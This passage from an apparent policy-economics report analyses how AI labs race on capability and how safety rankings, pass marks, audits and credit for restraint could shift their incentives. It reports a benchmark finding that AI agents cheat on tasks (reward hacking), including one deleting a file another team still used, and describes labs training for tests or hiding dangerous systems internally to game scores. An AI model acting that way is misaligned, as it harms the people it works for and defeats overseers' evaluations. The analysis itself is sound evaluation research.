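Flattening the prize makes a weak inspection system more useful because it reduces what a lab gains by secretly breaking a common rule. When all three labs are bound by Gan's rule, one that breaks it by finishing a month early adds about 2.7% to the value it can expect to own, after allowing for its share of the extra danger. For a lab worth $1 trillion, that is $27 billion. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty has to exceed $54 billion to deter the lab. If rank decides a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, the gain falls to about $14 billion and the necessary penalty to $28 billion.

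Inspectors would have to see what a lab does with its chips, which is harder than counting them. Large training runs are easy to notice, but a limit on their size would not cover the many smaller experiments that lead to new methods. A lab could also label capability research as safety work, sometimes honestly, since training a model to follow instructions serves both purposes.

The accord's outside auditors, who will already be inside the labs checking controls during training, could also record how each lab divides its computing power and tell the other labs when one exceeds its limit. This would shorten the detection lag that makes pacing fragile in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The accord doesn't ask for this, and it doesn't require companies to publish their audit results.

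### Labs outside the rule

Every company that signed the accord is American. If American labs are to stay ahead of a foreign rival, a rule that covers only them can delay them by no more than their lead. A six-month lead would allow a delay of about four months. In Gan's model, the American labs would produce that delay by cutting capability research from 50% to 25% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 66%, not counting any danger from the foreign rival. Lowering it to 47% would take a one-year delay, which requires either a longer lead or the foreign lab's agreement.

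## Whether prestige could be attached to safety

Common rules and shared winnings change how much a lab gains by coming first, but the public could also change what a lab has to do to get there. *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (PYMNTS, November 2026) reported that the frontier had "changed hands again" because Claude Fable 5.2 had passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a capability index. It also covered OpenAI's decision to offer its cybersecurity model only to vetted users, but that kind of caution doesn't move a lab up the index.

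Labs can all become richer at once, but prestige depends on rank, so one lab can gain it only if others lose it. What earns prestige can change, though. Journalists, engineers and job applicants could come to admire the safest lab as they now admire the most capable one, and this wouldn't require a law or prize money. Students have paid to climb a ranking that earned them nothing, which suggests that rank alone can motivate people, and also that some of them will cheat.

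### How a ranking creates status

In *Contests for Status*, Moldovanu, Sela and Shi (2007) asked how an organizer should group contestants who compete only for status to maximize their total effort. A contestant's status is the number of contestants in lower groups minus the number in higher groups. If five labs each have their own rank, status runs from 4 for the leader to −4 for the lab in last place. The labs' statuses add up to zero however they are grouped.

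Grouping still affects effort, because a line between two groups gives the labs near it something to compete for. Suppose each lab knows only its own ability, which is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range. For five such labs, the formula in the paper gives:

| How the ranking groups five labs | Status, from best to worst | Total effort, compared with a full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab has its own rank | 4, 2, 0, −2, −4 | 100% |
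| The top three tie, and the others have their own ranks | 2, 2, 2, −2, −4 | 80% |
| The top two tie, and so do the other three | 3, 3, −2, −2, −2 | 75% |
| One winner, and the other four tie | 4, −1, −1, −1, −1 | 50% |
| All five tie | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0% |

Moldovanu and colleagues proved that the ranking that produces the most effort always has a single contestant at the top. Whether the others should have separate ranks depends on the failure rate of ability, which is the density of contestants at a given level divided by the share above that level. If the failure rate rises with ability, as it does here, giving every contestant a separate rank produces the most effort, though the best division into two groups still produces at least half as much. If high ability is rare enough, the organizer does better with one winner and a single group for everyone else.

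An organizer could use these results to encourage work on safety by publishing a detailed safety ranking, and to calm the capability race by sorting labs into broad capability groups. A capability index that listed only which labs were at the frontier would take away much of the prestige of a one-point lead. But in the table, effort falls by only a fifth if the top three labs tie and the rest keep their own ranks, since the labs below compete hard to join the top group. Anyone with the underlying test scores could also still publish the full ranking.

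If status comes only from money, the organizer instead gets the most effort by giving one contestant a large prize and everyone else the same small one. Prestige in AI already depends partly on money, because people admire companies with enormous valuations. The more prestige depends on money, the less a safety ranking can redirect it.

*Grading exams* (Dubey and Geanakoplos, 2010) found that students who care about rank often work harder under broad grades than under exact marks. Suppose Lab A would score 90 on safety if it worked hard and 80 if it didn't, while Lab B would score 70 or 60. If exact scores are published, Lab A ranks first either way, so neither lab can change its rank by working harder. If the public sees only whether each lab scored at least 85, Lab A has to work hard to rank above Lab B.

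This conflicts with the case for a full ranking because the models make different assumptions. In the model by Moldovanu and colleagues, contestants don't know each other's abilities and can adjust their effort in small steps. Dubey and Geanakoplos mainly considered students who know each other's abilities and either work or don't. Frontier labs know a good deal about one another, so broad grades may suit them better when one lab is well ahead.

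Dubey and Geanakoplos also found that an absolute standard often works better than grading on a curve. Safety adds another reason to prefer an absolute standard, because a curve gives some lab an A even if every lab is dangerous. An absolute standard could give every lab an A, however, which would make the grade less prestigious. Besley argues in *Status Incentives* that a status reward has to be scarce and needs "a well-defined rule that rewards only the deserving". For a safety grade, the rule matters more than the scarcity, because the incentive would be less needed if every lab had earned an A.

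### A score that counts safety

The worked example in which labs divide their budgets between capability and safety can show how much a different ranking might achieve. In the original version, a lab's chance of winning equals its share of total capability spending. Suppose the public instead ranks a lab that spends a share x on capability by the score

x × (1 − x)^w

The power w is the weight on safety. At w = 0, the ranking counts only capability, as before. At w = 1, a 1% increase in the safety share raises the score as much as a 1% increase in the capability share.

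If all N labs spend the same share, a lab that raises x slightly still loses 1/N² because the industry becomes less likely to survive. But its score now rises at a proportional rate of 1/x − w/(1 − x), because it gains points for capability and loses points for safety. With k standing for (N − 1)v, where v is the share of value awarded by rank, the loss and gain balance when

1 = k × ((1 − x)/x − w), and therefore x = k/(1 + k + kw)

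In a winner-take-all contest (v = 1), the share of each budget that goes to capability, which is also the chance of catastrophe, is:

| Weight on safety | Two labs | Three labs | Five labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| w = 1 | 33% | 40% | 44% |
| w = 2 | 25% | 29% | 31% |

With three labs, capability spending falls from 67% at w = 0 to 40% at w = 1. The labs would also spend 40% if they competed on capability alone but each counted the damage to all three. In a winner-take-all contest, the two amounts match for any number of labs. Competition for the new score makes up for each lab's indifference to its rivals' losses. Extra competitors also do less harm at w = 1, where capability spending stays below 50% however many labs compete, whereas at w = 0 it approaches 100% as the number of labs grows.

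All of this assumes the public can see real safety work. Labs can also spend on display, meaning anything that raises the safety score without making AI safer, such as a polished report or training aimed at a particular test. If a cheap report earns the maximum safety score, every lab publishes one. Their safety scores are then identical, so only capability affects their ranking, and capability spending returns to 67%.

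The outcome can be even worse if there is no maximum score, because the labs then compete in display as well. For three labs in a winner-take-all contest with w = 1, the budgets become:

| Cost of display, compared with safety work that earns the same score | Capability | Real safety work | Display | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% or more | 40% | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| 50% | 40% | 40% | 20% | 60% |
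| 40% | 40% | 33% | 27% | 67% |
| 25% | 40% | 27% | 33% | 73% |
| Almost nothing | 40% | 20% | 40% | 80% |

When display costs at least two-thirds as much as real work, labs spend nothing on it, because real work also protects them from a catastrophe. When it costs 40% as much, the new ranking has no benefit. Below that, the public would be safer with a ranking that ignored safety. Capability spending is 40% in every row, so someone who checked only whether labs had cut it would think the ranking had worked.

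### Current safety rankings

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closest to a general safety ranking of AI companies. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from advanced technology. For the July 2026 edition, it gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew about against an absolute standard. They chose for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades:

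| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | B− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | B− | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D− | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | D− | F |

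Existential safety covers plans and research for controlling AI that is at least as capable as people. Every company did better on sharing information than on existential safety. One explanation is that publishing documents is much cheaper than finding a way to control such systems, though the experts may also have judged existential safety more strictly. On some indicators, companies get credit for actions that cost very little, such as answering the institute's own survey or endorsing a statement against superintelligence that the institute organized. None of the 37 indicators measures how much a lab spends on safety, and the institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report.

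*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies only on what they disclose, using 100 yes-or-no indicators on matters such as training data, risk tests and energy use. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. One indicator covers how a company divides its computing power among the teams that build and release a model. Detailed disclosure of this split by every frontier lab would be far more useful for measuring safety effort than counts of papers or job titles.

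The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which ranks models by how they behave, on December 1, 2026. The tracker has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models, and Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that labs can't train on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes Gray Swan's test of reward hacking, or cheating to complete a task. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

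OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and the seven best models all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's rates varied widely, with 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A company could therefore advertise its best-behaved model while many of its customers use a much worse one.

Private tests make it harder for labs to merely appear safe, which is an improvement on grading documents. But the tracker measures released models, so it can't show what a lab does with systems it uses only internally. It also rewards some safety work that customers already pay for, such as stopping agents from deleting their files. GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with the most capable public model, which suggests a lab can do well on this test without giving up a high capability rank.

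Prestige from safety is also split among several winners. Anthropic came first on the Future of Life Institute's index, OpenAI's model did best on Gray Swan's cheating test, and IBM led on transparency. Each can advertise the ranking it won, as labs already do with capability benchmarks.

### Whether any lab changed its conduct

The transparency index offers the most direct evidence that an AI ranking changed what companies did. For the 2024 edition, its researchers asked companies to submit reports on their own practices, and 14 did. These companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators, and some set up internal procedures to prepare the reports. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024.

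The improvement cost the companies little, and much of it did not last. In 2025 the average score fell to about 41. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14. Part of the fall came from new questions and new companies, but some companies also disclosed less than before. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped reporting how much computing power and energy it used for training.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to seek a high one. IBM's 95 points brought it far less attention than a lab gets for leading on capability.

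The AI Safety Index shows less sign of having changed conduct. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place after publishing a fuller safety framework, but European and American laws were about to require more disclosure anyway. xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and this time it didn't answer the survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) highlighted the most worrying finding, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development. The reviewers criticized Anthropic sharply for this, but the company kept its C+ and first place. If rivals also break their promises, a ranking can't make the leader keep one that would slow it down.

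Gray Swan's tracker is too new to have had an effect. OpenAI's advertising for GPT-6 Astra suggests that labs value a reputation for safety, but they may value claiming to do safety work more than doing it.

### Who rates the raters

Raters often depend on the companies they rate. On a page titled *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, Gray Swan offers frontier labs evaluations to cite when they release a model. A company that ranks its potential customers has a reason to avoid offending them, even if it never acts on that reason.

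Nonprofits can have similar conflicts. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, the evaluator received 32% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. These donations came without conditions, and Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations. Publishing the figures lets readers judge the conflict but doesn't remove it.

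*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticizes a standard that a group of evaluators wrote to protect their independence. The standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also can't stop a lab from using the prospect of future access to influence a current evaluation, since an evaluator who needs the lab's permission to test its next model has a reason to judge the current one leniently.

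An experiment in India suggests how much such pressure can matter and how to reduce it. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied 473 industrial plants in Gujarat that had to hire pollution auditors. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors check a sample of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report that a plant met the limit when it didn't, and the plants cut their pollution. AI labs could pay into a similar fund without choosing who tests their models.

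### What ratings did in other fields

Companies with poor ratings seem to respond most. In 2010 Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel published a study of several hundred firms that an independent agency had rated on their environmental record. Firms with poor initial ratings later improved their environmental performance more than other firms, especially where improvement was cheap or likely to benefit the firm. This fits the results of the transparency index, where large AI companies avoided the bottom of the ranking but did not try to reach the top.

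In an earlier study with David Levine, Chatterji and Toffel compared the same agency's environmental ratings with firms' pollution. The agency's list of concerns about a firm, such as fines and emissions, summarized past pollution fairly well and slightly predicted future pollution. Its list of strengths, such as promising programs, didn't predict pollution at all. Incidents and failed tests may therefore be a better basis for a safety index than a lab's plans.

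Restaurant hygiene grading was long the best-known success. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to post the grade from their latest inspection, with an A for scores of 90 or more. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores rose, customers began to respond to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell 20%. Revenue at restaurants with an A rose about 6%.

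The health result did not hold up when Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader repeated the analysis with better data in 2019. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state shortly before the grades began, so illness was bound to fall afterwards. Nearby counties that had not changed their grading showed the same drop. Restaurants probably responded to the cards, since their scores rose, but there is no longer good evidence that the cards reduced illness.

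Heart surgery is a clearer example of how publishing safety records can cause harm. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began to publish death rates for heart bypass operations by hospital and surgeon. New York's death rate, adjusted for how sick the patients were, fell from 4.17% in 1989 to 2.45% in 1992. But surgeons can also lower their own rates by turning away patients whose risks the adjustment doesn't fully capture. In a survey of Pennsylvania doctors, 63% of heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find surgeons for such patients.

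David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite avoided this problem by following all elderly heart attack patients, whether or not they had an operation. They compared the two states with others between 1987 and 1994. Operations shifted toward healthier patients, costs rose and sicker patients did worse. The published death rates did not reflect this harm because they excluded patients who never had surgery.

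A lab could do something similar by using its most dangerous systems only internally, where no ranking would include them. Its published scores would improve even if the danger had moved inside the company. A safety ranking therefore has to cover every powerful system a lab runs, as Dranove and colleagues covered every patient.

Law schools show how a ranking can come to dominate an organization's decisions. Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed more than 200 people, many of them administrators, about the annual ranking by the magazine *U.S. News & World Report*. Some schools moved applicants with weak test scores into part-time programs, which the ranking did not count at the time. Others hired their own graduates for temporary jobs to count them as employed, or shifted scholarships from students who needed money to those with high scores. In 2012 the American Bar Association fined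 the University of Illinois's law school $250,000 for publishing false admissions data.

Many deans disliked the ranking but thought they couldn't ignore it, because a school that fell would lose applicants and donors. A safety ranking with that much influence would get the labs' attention, but it would also pressure safety teams to work on whatever it measured and neglect other dangers.

In each of these cases the measured score improved. Whether the outcome also improved depended on how well the score tracked it and how easily people could raise the score without improving the outcome. Restaurants cause illnesses and surgeons lose patients every year, so researchers could eventually check the scores against results. Catastrophic risk is hard to measure this way because a lab with an excellent safety score might have no disasters until its first catastrophe.

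### Four ways to give safety prestige

| Design | Who has to adopt it | How a lab could game it | What would show that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate safety ranking | An evaluator, and customers, recruits or investors who act on the results | Publish more documents and train for the tests | Labs that gain a grade attract more customers or staff, and labs move chips to safety work to gain one |
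| Combined score | The operators of the main capability rankings | Lobby over the weights, or promote a ranking that leaves safety out | Labs spend more on real safety work after the weight on safety rises |
| Pass mark before a model can appear in a capability ranking | The same operators, who must be willing to leave out a famous model | Do just enough to pass, or submit a safer version than customers get | Labs delay launches to fix failures, and surprise retests confirm the results |
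| Credit for restraint | Journalists, recruits and evaluators | Announce an early launch date and then "delay" it, or hold back a model while research continues | The lab's research slows, and rivals slow down too |

**A separate ranking** is the easiest to start, because evaluators don't need anyone's permission. Its effect depends on how much a safety rank is worth to a lab. Suppose three labs compete in the worked example and capability rank decides half of the industry's value, so each lab spends 50% of its budget on capability. A perfectly accurate safety ranking that decided another tenth of the value would reduce capability spending only to 45%, while one that decided the whole other half would reduce it to 33%. Nobody has measured how much a safety rank is worth, but Wan and colleagues' results suggest it is worth little.

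Grade boundaries offer a way to test whether a safety grade is itself worth something to a lab. On the usual American scale, Anthropic's score of 2.66 was 0.04 points short of a B− and OpenAI's 2.28 was 0.02 short of a C+. If a small rise lifts a lab to the next grade and its job applications or sales then jump, the grade itself probably has value. Nine companies are too few for a reliable estimate, so results for individual models, like Gray Swan's, would be more useful.

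**A combined score** doesn't need a separate audience, because it adds safety to a ranking that people already follow. If the operator multiplies the capability and safety scores, as in the worked example, a lab with no safety at all can't make up for it with extra capability, as it could if the operator added them. Choosing the weight is difficult because people can disagree in good faith about how many points of coding skill to give up for a lower chance of helping a terrorist, and each lab will favor the weight that puts it first. Customers who only want to know which model writes the best code would also look for a ranking based on coding alone.

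**A pass mark** avoids most of that argument, because the operator only has to decide whether a model is safe enough to list. In the worked example with three labs and a winner-take-all prize, listing only labs that spend at least 60% of their budgets on safety would cut capability spending to 40%, the same level as under a combined score with w = 1. A mark of 33% or less would change nothing, since labs already spend that much on safety. Once labs meet the mark, spending more on safety would not improve their rank.

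An evaluation can also attract more companies by reporting less detail. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2014) explain in *Coarse Grades* that an organization of middling quality may avoid an evaluation that would publish its exact score but apply for one that reports only a pass. The public then learns more overall, even though each result is less precise. This matters for AI because four of the nine companies didn't answer the Future of Life Institute's survey.

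The operator of a ranking must be willing to exclude models that fail the safety pass mark. A capability ranking without the most famous model would look incomplete, and a rival ranking could list that model the same day. Sports federations can disqualify athletes who fail drug tests because they control the event. Even so, Lance Armstrong won seven Tours de France while doping and lost the titles only in 2012. A pass mark for AI would probably work only if several major rankings adopted it together, or if large customers such as governments refused models that had failed.

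**Credit for restraint** would directly reward a lab for slowing down, unlike the other designs. To hold three labs to the pace of Gan's common rule, credit for a month's delay would have to match what a lab gains by breaking that rule and finishing a month early, which is about $27 billion for a lab worth $1 trillion. Prestige among journalists and engineers is unlikely to be worth that much, though a smaller credit could still slow a lab somewhat.

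A real pause is a more convincing sign of caution than a longer safety plan, because the lab gives up much more by pausing. But a lab can delay a release without slowing its research, so credit should depend on how much computing power it took away from capability research. An auditor with access to the lab's records could confirm that amount.

The AI Safety Index has so far had little restraint by labs to grade. Among OpenAI's achievements, it listed the company's call for global institutions that could slow development, but it noted that the labs' calls for a pause all depended on others stopping too. The July edition covered evidence only up to June 3, before OpenAI paused training twice and Anthropic delayed its latest model. The institute publishes the index about twice a year, and the next edition could be the first to show whether a lab that slows down gets a better grade than one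 that only says it would.
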